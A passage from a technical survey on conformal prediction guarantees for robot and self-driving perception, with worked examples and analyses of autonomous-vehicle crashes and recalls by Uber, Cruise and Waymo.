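A guarantee per scene is the strictest of the three. If voxel errors were independent and each of the 1,000 voxels had a 0.1% chance of being missed, only 37% of scenes would have no error. Getting 95% of scenes fully right would require a miss rate of about one voxel in 20,000. Real errors cluster, so the target is less extreme than this but still demanding. The guarantee also allows all four pedestrians to be missed in the 5% of scenes that may fail.

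*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) takes this approach for robots that map a place as they move through it. Each calibration environment contributes one score, its worst mapping error. The method gives each cell a set of possible classes, and the guarantee jointly covers all the cells that the robot detects along its path. At α = 0.05 this requires at least 19 calibration environments, regardless of how many cells each contains. Some navigation methods similarly calibrate one margin that has to contain every obstacle in a scene.

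### Protecting people and cyclists with α-OCC

*α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to protect rare classes in occupancy maps predicted from camera images. The work mainly used SemanticKITTI and KITTI-360, two driving datasets with 0.2 m voxels. In SemanticKITTI, 92.91% of the voxels are empty, 0.01% belong to cyclists and 0.007% to pedestrians, so pedestrians make up about 0.1% of the occupied voxels.

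The method has two levels. The geometric level decides which voxels are occupied, and the semantic level then lists the possible classes for those voxels. The geometric level uses class-conditional calibration, so that a chosen share of the voxels of each protected class, such as "person", come out as occupied. The score is

p_empty × log(p_empty / ε) + sum of p × log p over all other classes

where each p is a probability from the model and ε is a very small constant. A voxel counts as occupied if its score is at or below the threshold of any protected class.

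The first term is large when the model is confident that the voxel is empty. The second is lower when the remaining probability is spread over many classes, which Su and colleagues say is typical of rare objects. Suppose two voxels each have a 60% probability of being empty. In the first voxel, the remaining 40% is all "car", and the second term is −0.37. In the second voxel, it is split equally among four classes, and the term is −0.92. The second voxel is therefore marked as occupied before the first.

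The semantic level is class-conditional too. If the geometric level misses at most 10% of person voxels and the semantic level leaves out "person" for at most 10% of the rest, at least 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of person voxels have "person" in their list. Voxels that the geometric level marks as empty get no list, which keeps the average number of classes small.

In one test on SemanticKITTI, the uncalibrated model marked 20.7% of person voxels as occupied. The geometric level raised this to 30%, and the IoU for all occupied space fell only slightly, from 45.9% to 44.4%. The map still marked 70% of person voxels as free. As with pixel-wise losses, the danger depends on whether the map shows a few voxels of every pedestrian, which may be enough to make the vehicle brake, or misses most pedestrians entirely.

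The guarantees in the class-list experiments were also weak for hard classes. Su and colleagues set the permitted error rate for each class by reducing the model's own error rate by a fixed share, 14% in the main comparison. In their example, the model has a 90% error rate for "person", and a 10% reduction gives a permitted rate of 81%. The method can therefore meet its target while leaving "person" out of the list for 81% of person voxels.

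On the nuScenes version of Occ3D, ordinary conformal prediction missed the target coverage by an average of 19 percentage points per class, compared with 0.7 for both α-OCC and standard class-conditional calibration. The lists from α-OCC were about 7% shorter than the class-conditional ones on this dataset, and up to 79% shorter on SemanticKITTI.

The SemanticKITTI results may not carry over to a new drive. Su and colleagues randomly divided the dataset's validation part into calibration and test data. According to *VoxSAOR* (2026), that part is a single sequence of 815 scans, so the calibration and test data came from the same drive. The dataset also contains ghost trails behind moving people, and some of these trails count as person voxels in the recall figure.

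Newer work has improved the labels and uncertainty estimates more than the unit of the guarantee. *VoxSAOR* models noise in the data and reports uncertainty separately for empty and non-empty voxels, so that the empty ones do not dominate the average. Neighbouring cells and successive scans are not independent, which can push a robot's coverage below its target. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) combines the maps of several robots to restore that coverage. But the guarantee applies to the share of map queries answered correctly, so a pedestrian missing from the map can still fall within the permitted errors.

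### Discs around a centre point

Motion prediction usually predicts where the centre of each road user will be over the next few seconds. The natural nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and actual centres. If the calibrated threshold is 0.5 m, the prediction set is a disc of radius 0.5 m around the predicted centre, and it contains the actual centre at the chosen rate. The guarantee does not cover the road user's length, heading or joints.

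Take a bus 12 m long and 2.5 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. The predictor places its centre exactly right but assumes that it is driving straight ahead, when it has actually turned by 20 degrees to pull out. The score is zero. Each front corner is 6 m ahead of the centre and 1.25 m to the side, so the corner on the side of the turn reaches

6 × sin 20° + 1.25 × cos 20° = 3.23 m

sideways from the centre. A planner that adds half the bus's width to the disc keeps only 1.75 m clear. The near side of a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the neighbouring lane is 2.6 m from the bus's centre, so the corner of the bus reaches 63 cm into the car's path.

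The predicted length can also be wrong. If the predictor mistakes the bus for an 8 m truck with the same centre, the bus extends 2 m beyond the predicted truck at each end. When a 7 m rear section of an articulated bus swings out by 20 degrees, its far end moves 2.4 m sideways, even if the centre and heading of the front section match the prediction.

The simplest fix is to add a radius that contains the whole object whichever way it faces. For the 12 m bus, that is half the diagonal, 6.13 m. With the 0.5 m disc, the planner has to stay 6.63 m from the predicted centre, which blocks the neighbouring lane and part of the one beyond it. This works much better for pedestrians, whose length and width are similar.

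For long vehicles, engineers can include the heading in the score. If calibration limits the heading error to 5 degrees and the centre error to 0.5 m at the same time, the bus reaches at most 2.27 m sideways, and the car can pass with 33 cm to spare. *FloCOS* (2026) predicts the whole area that a surrounding vehicle will occupy. It counts a vehicle as covered only if the predicted area contains the entire vehicle at every prediction step up to a chosen horizon.

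### A shape bound for falling objects

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) combines a conformal region for an object's centre with a bound on its shape. In simulation, a four-legged robot has to avoid a loose ceiling fixture, a stack of blocks hit by a ball, and falling dominoes. A vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, predicts what will happen and when. For the fixture, a motion model then calculates the path of its fall.

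Each calibration example is a complete recorded episode. Its score is the largest position error over all listed objects, observation times and future times, with each error divided by a scale that reflects how large errors usually are at that point. With 1,000 episodes and a miscoverage level of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. The predicted occupied area is a disc around the expected position, and its radius is the sum of three parts:

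- the calibrated position error,
- a known radius that contains the object in any orientation,
- the spread between possible timings of the event, such as different moments at which the fixture could come loose.

If the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes and the known radii are correct, these discs contain all the listed objects at all the listed times in at least 95% of episodes. The guarantee applies per episode, so a single missed block makes the episode a failure even if several others are predicted well.

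Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only objects listed in advance, so it leaves out a second loose fixture that nobody listed. The objects' motion must not depend on what the robot does, which excludes a stack that the robot knocks over. The guarantee also does not cover the moments between the listed times or ensure that the robot can get out of the way.

The moments between checks matter more at road speeds. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, cross at right angles at 15 m/s. If they could pass through each other, their outlines would overlap for at most 0.42 seconds, so a planner that checks every 0.5 seconds could miss the collision. *FloCOS* has the same limit, since it rules out collisions only at its prediction steps. For the blocks and dominoes, Kim and colleagues predict positions every 0.5 seconds and check the robot's path at least every 0.15 seconds,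 but the extra checks use positions that the guarantee does not cover.

A separate safety filter handles the robot's response. It simulates an emergency stop against the predicted areas and changes the robot's command before that stop becomes impossible. In one trial, the robot began to brake 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot's motion, so it does not prove that the legs can follow the command.

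| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Filter using current obstacle positions only | 20.0% |
| OmniVLA, a learned navigation model | 37.3% |
| Emergency-stop filter using current positions | 43.3% |
| Predictive Semantic Safety without the conformal margin | 98.7% |
| Predictive Semantic Safety | 99.3% |

Adding the conformal margin increased the number of safe episodes from 148 to 149 out of 150. Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the events. A robot that stopped also counted as safe, even if it never reached its goal. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for the value of prediction, but almost none about whether the margin prevents collisions.

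### Spheres around a robot arm

A collision involves two bodies, and the uncertain one can be the robot's own. Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, trained a network to predict the space that a seven-joint robot arm sweeps through during a planned movement. The network predicts the centre and radius of a sphere around each joint for each short time interval, and a geometric construction fills in the links between them. The score is

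distance between the true and predicted centres + true radius − predicted radius

or zero if that is negative. This is the smallest amount by which the predicted sphere has to grow to contain the true one. Unlike a centre-point score, it includes errors in size as well as position. The labels are also unusually reliable, because the researchers calculate them from the arm's known geometry instead of relying on annotators.

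With 100,000 calibration examples, the 99.9% thresholds ranged from 0.05 cm near the base to 0.75 cm at the far end of the arm. If each sphere fails with probability at most ε, Kwon and colleagues give a guarantee of (1 − ε)^8 for the whole arm in one time interval, or about 99.2% with ε = 0.001. Their proof assumes that the errors of separate joints are independent, but adding the eight miss rates gives at most 0.8%, and so the same 99.2%, without that assumption. Over 50 intervals, the same addition would allow a failure in up to 40% of movements, though the actual rate could be far lower.

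In 100 simulated scenes with ten obstacles each, the arm reached its goal 87 times and never hit anything. With the planner cuRobo, it reached the goal 59 times and collided in the other 41 scenes. The obstacles were stationary cubes, and the planner was given their exact positions and shapes. On a real workbench, that information would come from perception, and an obstacle missing from the map would be outside the guarantee however well the spheres covered the arm.

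## Crashes and recalls in which detection was not enough

A vehicle can also hit an object that its sensors have detected if its software incorrectly estimates where the object is going, what the object is attached to or how hard it is. No public evidence shows that any vehicle in the following events used conformal prediction, so the events show which object attributes matter on the road but are not evidence that a conformal guarantee failed.

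Most of the evidence comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and publishes detailed reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall notices, which the manufacturers write. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The notices are a few pages long, and any entry for the cause of the defect is blank or marked "not reported", so any explanation has to come from the description of what happened.

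### A pedestrian whose class kept changing

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

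The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Static |
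| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane, fully in its path |

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

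The prediction errors came before the delay in braking. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² without treating the situation as an emergency, as long as deceleration increased by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a stop from 20 m/s takes about 42 m, and the vehicle was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. For more than three seconds after the first detection, a correct prediction would therefore have allowed an ordinary stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

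A calibrated margin around the pedestrian's current position would hardly have helped. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have covered 5.5 m in the last 3.9 seconds, so a box could contain her completely at the start of that period and still lie well to the side of the vehicle's path.

A class set might have included "pedestrian" early on, but that alone would not have produced the right path. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. If the most probable class in the set had kept changing, and the software had still discarded the object's history each time, the set could have contained the true class in every frame without the software predicting the path correctly.

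It is also unclear which label annotators would give a person pushing a bicycle. If they chose "bicycle", the class would be correct at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds, but the predicted path was wrong both times.

Labels that record where each object is a few seconds later would reveal this kind of error. If the system predicts that someone walking at 1.4 m/s will stay still, the prediction is wrong by 2.8 m after two seconds, whatever class the system assigns them. Calibrating on such errors could have extended the predicted area into the vehicle's lane, but a guarantee averaged over all road users might still not cover the few who cross away from a crosswalk.

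After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the vehicle classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation combined all the changes, so it does not show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough by itself.

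### Articulated and towed vehicles

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden section would keep moving forward and take the rear section with it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down.

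The car hit the visible rear section of the bus, and the notice reports no error in that section's position. A box covering that section would therefore not have prevented the crash, and neither would a prediction set containing the class "bus". Separate boxes for each section, which some datasets use, fit a turning bus better, but they can also lead the software to extrapolate the front section after it has gone out of sight.

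The error was in predicting the bus's motion. Suppose a bus brakes at 2 m/s² and the software expects it to keep its speed. The predicted position is 1 m too far ahead after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. To capture this error, a score has to compare the predicted and actual positions of the bus's rear over those seconds, not just assess the current box. Cruise updated the software in all 300 vehicles two days after the crash and says the problem would not recur, but the notice does not explain what the update changed.

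In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software in 444 vehicles.

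The notice does not include the motion the software predicted, but it describes the pickup as "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", which suggests that the software may have expected the pickup to follow the tow truck. If so, the pickup's box and class could both have been right. Even a correct heading could mislead a predictor, because annotators normally define heading by the front of a vehicle, and the pickup was travelling backwards.

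A label linking the two vehicles would help only if the software also learned how the towed vehicle moves relative to the one towing it. An ordinary trailer follows the vehicle in front, but this pickup did not. Calibrating on the area that the towed vehicle actually occupies over the next few seconds would be safer, but it requires enough recordings of unusual towing to set a separate threshold.

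### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 6 m with her underneath, causing severe injuries. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) used it to reconstruct the sequence of events.

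| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, whom the Cruise car is tracking correctly |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car loses the track and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | It starts to brake and steer because it detects "occupied space" ahead |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and registers a side collision |
| 1.8 s | It stops, then almost immediately starts to pull over |
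| 8.8 s | It stops again, after her legs have made a wheel slip |

The braking before impact shows that it is useful to detect occupied space even without classifying what fills it. Koopman points out that the car stopped because something was in the way, not because it was still tracking a pedestrian. Exponent found that the unstable classification did not contribute to the later dragging. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles like a pedestrian, so a class set containing "pedestrian" would not have changed its decision.

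Position did matter, because the software compared the collision with an object track that did not match the pedestrian's real position and concluded that she had hit the side of the car. The programmed response to a side collision was to pull over. A set of possible positions that included her real one might have prevented the pullover, provided that the software kept the car stopped whenever any position in the set was in front of the car or under it.

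Her feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman adds that the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar near the moment of impact. Labels drawn mainly from lidar points would be poor in the area that the car's body hides.

There is also very little calibration data. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, it would take almost a billion miles to collect the 99 examples needed for a finite threshold at α = 0.01. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles before the crash. Staged tests with dummies could provide examples much sooner, but the guarantee would then apply to collisions like the staged ones.

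A simpler label would be whether the space under the car is clear or occupied. After a collision, the car could move only if "clear" was the sole label in its prediction set. If the sensors could not detect what was under the car, the set would have to contain both labels and the car would stay where it was. However, a stationary car in fast traffic can cause another crash.

Other parts of the system also contributed. The map had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place, so the software did not recognise that the car had already stopped in an acceptable position. Cruise calls this a contributing factor but not a leading cause. Before the crash, the software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. Even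 with perfect prediction sets for both, the planner would not have anticipated their collision, because it did not compare their paths.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car should have been more cautious because it had already detected a person stranded in traffic and then struck by another vehicle.

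Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. The company says that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the impact.

### Poles, chains and flood water

In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says that such a collision could happen if the perception system gave a pole a "low damage score", the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. The report does not define the score, which presumably estimates how much damage hitting the object would do.

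The perception output therefore did include the pole. A larger box around it would not have stopped a planner that allowed paths through the box. The class "pole" would have helped only if the planner used it to override the damage score.

Engineers could instead calibrate the damage estimate. As with distance, a one-sided score (the true damage minus the estimated damage) would give an upper limit, and the planner would avoid anything whose limit was too high.

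True damage is hard to use as a label because collecting it would mean driving into objects. Annotators could instead sort objects into those a car may touch, such as leaves and plastic bags, and those it may not. Hard objects would need their own threshold, because vegetation is far more common at the roadside and would dominate a shared one. An overly cautious threshold would make the car brake for a drifting bag.

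Waymo updated the software and the map for 672 vehicles. The new map includes a hard edge in front of poles, which protects the car even if the damage score is wrong. This works only for permanent objects, so the car still relies on perception to avoid a steel post that a builder put up yesterday.

Collisions with chains and gates are harder to analyse. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo reported, all between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. The notice attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection, but does not specify which applied in each collision.

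If the software never detected a chain, a box-level guarantee would not have counted the miss. If it detected the chain but treated it as harmless, a box that contained the whole chain would not have helped. For a gate, the label has to record whether it is open or closed, since the class is "gate" in both cases. Labeling the passage as "blocked" or "free" would cover both gates and chains, including thin ones that an occupancy grid might miss.

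The recall covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo had installed new software in its whole fleet by late December 2024 and says the software made such collisions much less likely. The recall notice gives no collision rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The report does not describe any damage. The hazard depended on the water's depth, which a box around an obstacle can't describe.

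In this case the car had already recognized that the water might be too deep to cross, so a prediction set that included this possibility would have changed the outcome only if the planner had to stop for it. An upper limit on depth would be more useful than an outline of the water, because a shallow puddle and a flooded underpass can look equally wide. But depth is hard to judge from a muddy surface, and if the limit were far above the true depth, the car would have to stop at many harmless puddles.

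Waymo's interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, but did not change how the vehicles assess water. This avoids the need to measure depth but depends on knowing in advance where floods are likely.

### School buses and closed lanes

A stopped school bus is both an obstacle and a traffic signal. Texas law, for example, requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped when the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) counts signs and signals mounted on school buses as traffic control devices. The class label "bus" does not indicate whether those signals are active.

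NHTSA began investigating after an incident in Atlanta in September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces such cases to a software release in August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. While the car was giving way to a school bus, the system could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

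The notice does not report that the software misread the lights or the stop arm, so a prediction set containing the correct signal state would probably have made no difference. The software misjudged what the bus driver intended, and the planner gave too much priority to clearing the way. Waymo changed this priority in 3,067 vehicles, which now put staying stopped for an active school bus first. That rule works even if the software still misjudges whether the driver intends to move.

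NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin in January 2026, after the recall, in which signal state was the problem. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

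A prediction set of {active, inactive} would have described the car's uncertainty well, and a planner that acts on the more demanding state would have waited, but the remote answer ruled out the correct state. If Waymo saved such an answer as a label, the calibration data would contain the same mistake. Engineers could prevent this by requiring a second opinion before an answer removes "active" from the set, though cars would then wait longer behind buses that have stopped for other reasons.

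The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the January incident. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is also looking into a similar incident that happened in Austin on 25 March.

Closed lanes are another case where the meaning of objects matters more than their position. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) mentions no collisions in these events.

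Even with a perfect box around every cone, a planner could avoid all the boxes and still drive through the gap between two cones. Larger boxes might happen to close the gap, but they would also narrow the open lane beside the cones. The useful label is whether the lane is open or closed, which depends on all the cones and signs together. Datasets whose annotators skip cones lack even the boxes needed to work out this label.

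According to the notice, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which is a perception error. Waymo says the Bay Area events may have happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software for 3,871 vehicles addresses both problems. It also makes the car slow down when it detects a possible construction zone, rather than only a definite one.

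### Separating perception from prediction and planning

A conformal guarantee for boxes and classes can reduce only perception errors. The table shows where the errors in each event occurred, according to the documents.

| Event | Perception | Prediction | Planning, map or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Changing class | Lost motion history | Delayed braking, inattentive operator |
| Articulated bus | None reported | Motion of the hidden section | None reported |
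| Towed pickup | None reported | Motion of the pickup | None reported |
| Pedestrian dragging | Wrong position, wrong type of collision | Nissan's collision not anticipated | Pulling over, map error |
| Utility pole | Low damage score | None reported | Missing road edge in the map |
| Chains and gates | Possible | Unclear | Possible |
| School buses, 2025 recall | None reported | Intentions of other vehicles | Priority for clearing the way |
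| School bus, January 2026 | Signal state uncertain | Unclear | Wrong remote answer |
| Flooded road | Depth unclear | None reported | Slowed but did not stop |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | Closure signs not recognised | Unclear | Unclear |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Possible | Unclear | Possible |

"None reported" does not mean that there was no perception error. The companies wrote the recall notices, which may describe a wrong prediction but omit a perception error that led to it. For example, the software might have mispredicted the pickup's motion because it had first mismeasured the pickup's angle.

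More detailed records could settle such questions. In its school bus investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users and an explanation of its decisions. If an object's measured position and speed were right but its predicted path was wrong, the error arose in prediction. If all three were right and the car still moved off, the error arose in planning.

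These events also show two calibration problems that better labels would not solve. First, vehicles in a fleet share software and can meet the same unusual object, as the two cars behind the pickup did, so their errors are not independent. Second, software releases introduced the faults behind the articulated bus crash and the 2025 school bus recall. Calibration scores from an earlier version would not have measured the new version's errors, so engineers need to recalibrate after any update that could change those errors.

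The last table lists what a prediction set would have to contain for each attribute.

| Attribute | Usual label | What a covering set would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Motion history | Box and class in each frame | The object's actual positions over the next few seconds |
| Articulation | A box for each section | The actual motion of the visible section |
| Towing | Box and heading | The whole area the towed vehicle will occupy |
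| Person under the car | Box around a visible person | "Occupied" for the space under the car |
| Hardness | Box and class | The actual damage from an impact |
| Thin or movable barrier | Box, if annotators drew one | "Blocked" for the passage |
| Water depth | Road surface | The actual depth |
| Signal state | The class "bus" | "Active" while the stop signals are on |
| Lane closure | A box around each cone | "Closed" for the lane |

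## Scores and labels built from the hazard itself

Engineers can make a conformal guarantee reflect harm more directly in two ways. They can keep physical labels, such as bounding boxes, and score only the errors that could lead to a collision. Or they can use the hazard as the label, marking a planned path safe or unsafe based on what happens when the vehicle follows it.

### Scoring the distance to the nearest surface

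For a vehicle that has to stop in time, engineers can use the signed distance error from the section on overlap scores. This error is the predicted distance to the object's nearest surface minus the labelled distance, so it is positive when the object is nearer than predicted. The table compares it with the overlap score for three objects straight ahead, whose boxes all have the right width.

| Object | Error in the predicted box | IoU | 1 − IoU | Distance score |
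|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, 12 m long | Near end 1 m too far away, far end correct | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.0 m |
| Car, 4.5 m long | Near end correct, far end 2.5 m too far away | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 m |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m deep | Whole box 0.2 m too near | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.2 m |

The two scores rank the detections in opposite orders. The pedestrian's box has the worst overlap, although it makes the vehicle stop only 20 cm early. The bus's box has the best overlap, but a vehicle that stopped half a metre short of that box would already have hit the bus.

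This score still needs a predicted box for every object. Scoring whole frames avoids that, and needs no rule for matching predicted boxes to labelled ones. The score is the distance the vehicle could drive before touching a predicted box, minus the distance it could drive before touching a labelled one. If the path is clear, the distance is set to an upper limit of, say, 100 m. A detector that misses a pedestrian 20 m ahead on an otherwise clear path then gets a score of 80 m. A phantom obstacle in front of a real one gives a negative score.

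The calibration set has to exclude frames with a clear path. If 95% of frames show nothing in the vehicle's path, nearly all the scores are zero or less, and at α = 0.1 the threshold can be zero even if the detector misses every obstacle. If every calibration frame has an obstacle in the path, a detector that misses more than about a tenth of them raises the threshold to tens of metres. The vehicle can then hardly move, which makes the problem obvious.

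Such a score also depends on the path, so engineers have to either fix the path before they calibrate or score every position the vehicle could be in.

### One room as one calibration example

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) developed a score built from the hazard itself for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms with chairs. A detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs, and the planner keeps the robot out of the boxes.

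Calibrating on the views from the robot's usual routes would not work well here. Larger boxes send the robot along different routes, where it sees the chairs from other angles and the detector may do worse. The score therefore doesn't depend on the route:

score of a room = smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes contain all visible chairs from every position

The researchers simulated 400 rooms of 8 × 8 m, each with one to five chairs, and used the same 2,000 sample points in every room. Each room's score comes from its worst view, so the 800,000 views give only 400 calibration examples. A missed chair also counts toward the score, as a missed signal did in the image-level railway guarantees.

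Dixit and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the one system they calibrated would contain the chairs in at least 85% of new rooms. This is stricter than requiring 85% on average over many calibration sets. With 400 calibration rooms, it means taking about the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. The resulting margin was 0.75 m, compared with 0.05 m for a method that averaged errors over rooms and positions.

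Both methods were tested in 100 new simulated rooms. A run counted as a misdetection if the space the planner considered free ever overlapped a chair's true box. In half of the tests, the planner gave ten times its usual weight to the remaining distance to the goal.

| Planner | Calibration | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Average over positions | 54% | 14% |
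| Original | Worst position | 0% | 0% |
| Changed | Average over positions | 64% | 2% |
| Changed | Worst position | 2% | 0% |

The worst-position margin met its target with both planners. The other method did not, but its results also show that a misdetection does not always lead to a collision, since a robot can treat part of a chair as free space and never go there. With the changed planner, this method's misdetections rose and its collisions fell, although the paper's main text associates the shift with higher collision rates.

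On a real robot in 30 rooms, the worst-position method stayed safe in 90% of trials. The averaging method had a misdetection in every room and hit a chair in half of them. The difference is large, but 30 trials are too few to confirm a safety rate of 85% (with 27 safe trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98%). The real rooms also held four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

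A margin of 0.75 m on each side takes up most of a 1.8 m gap. The robot recovers some of this space by combining views. It treats a spot as occupied only if every enlarged set of boxes so far has contained it, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. This is safe because the guarantee covers all the views of a room together. If each view had its own 90% guarantee and errors were independent, the boxes would contain the chairs in every one of 20 views only 12% of the time, and a miss in any view would delete part of a chair from the map.

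Further training can also reduce the margin. Dixit and colleagues replaced the usual IoU-based training loss because it does not encourage a predicted box to contain the true one. The main term of their new loss is the share of the true box left outside the predicted box, or one minus IoGT. With 200 rooms for training and 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate was only 76%. The smaller calibration set raises the threshold to about the 94th smallest of 100 scores, where a few difficult rooms decide the margin.

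The guarantee covers stationary obstacles visible from the sample points. The planner has to handle hidden areas itself, and it relies on the robot's position and dynamics being known. *Predictive Semantic Safety*, discussed in the section on occupancy grids, also uses one score per episode but includes moving objects.

A target of 85% would be too low for most products. To reach 99% of rooms with the same confidence, engineers would need at least 459 calibration rooms, and the worst of these alone would determine the margin.

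### Do learned scores keep their coverage?

Engineers can also train a network to produce the score, as in the example with 13 features per detection. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* states that this preserves the conformal guarantee. This holds in principle if the network is fixed before calibration, the calibration data are separate from the training data, and the threshold is set at the usual rank among the calibration scores.

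For boxes, the measured coverage supports the claim. With the main detector, it averaged 90.2% on COCO, 89.6% on BDD100K and 88.7% on Cityscapes, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. But coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones. The researchers chose this imbalance by training the network towards 90% coverage for small objects and 85% for large ones. On the road, the lower coverage for large objects has the same drawback for close objects as fixed pixel margins.

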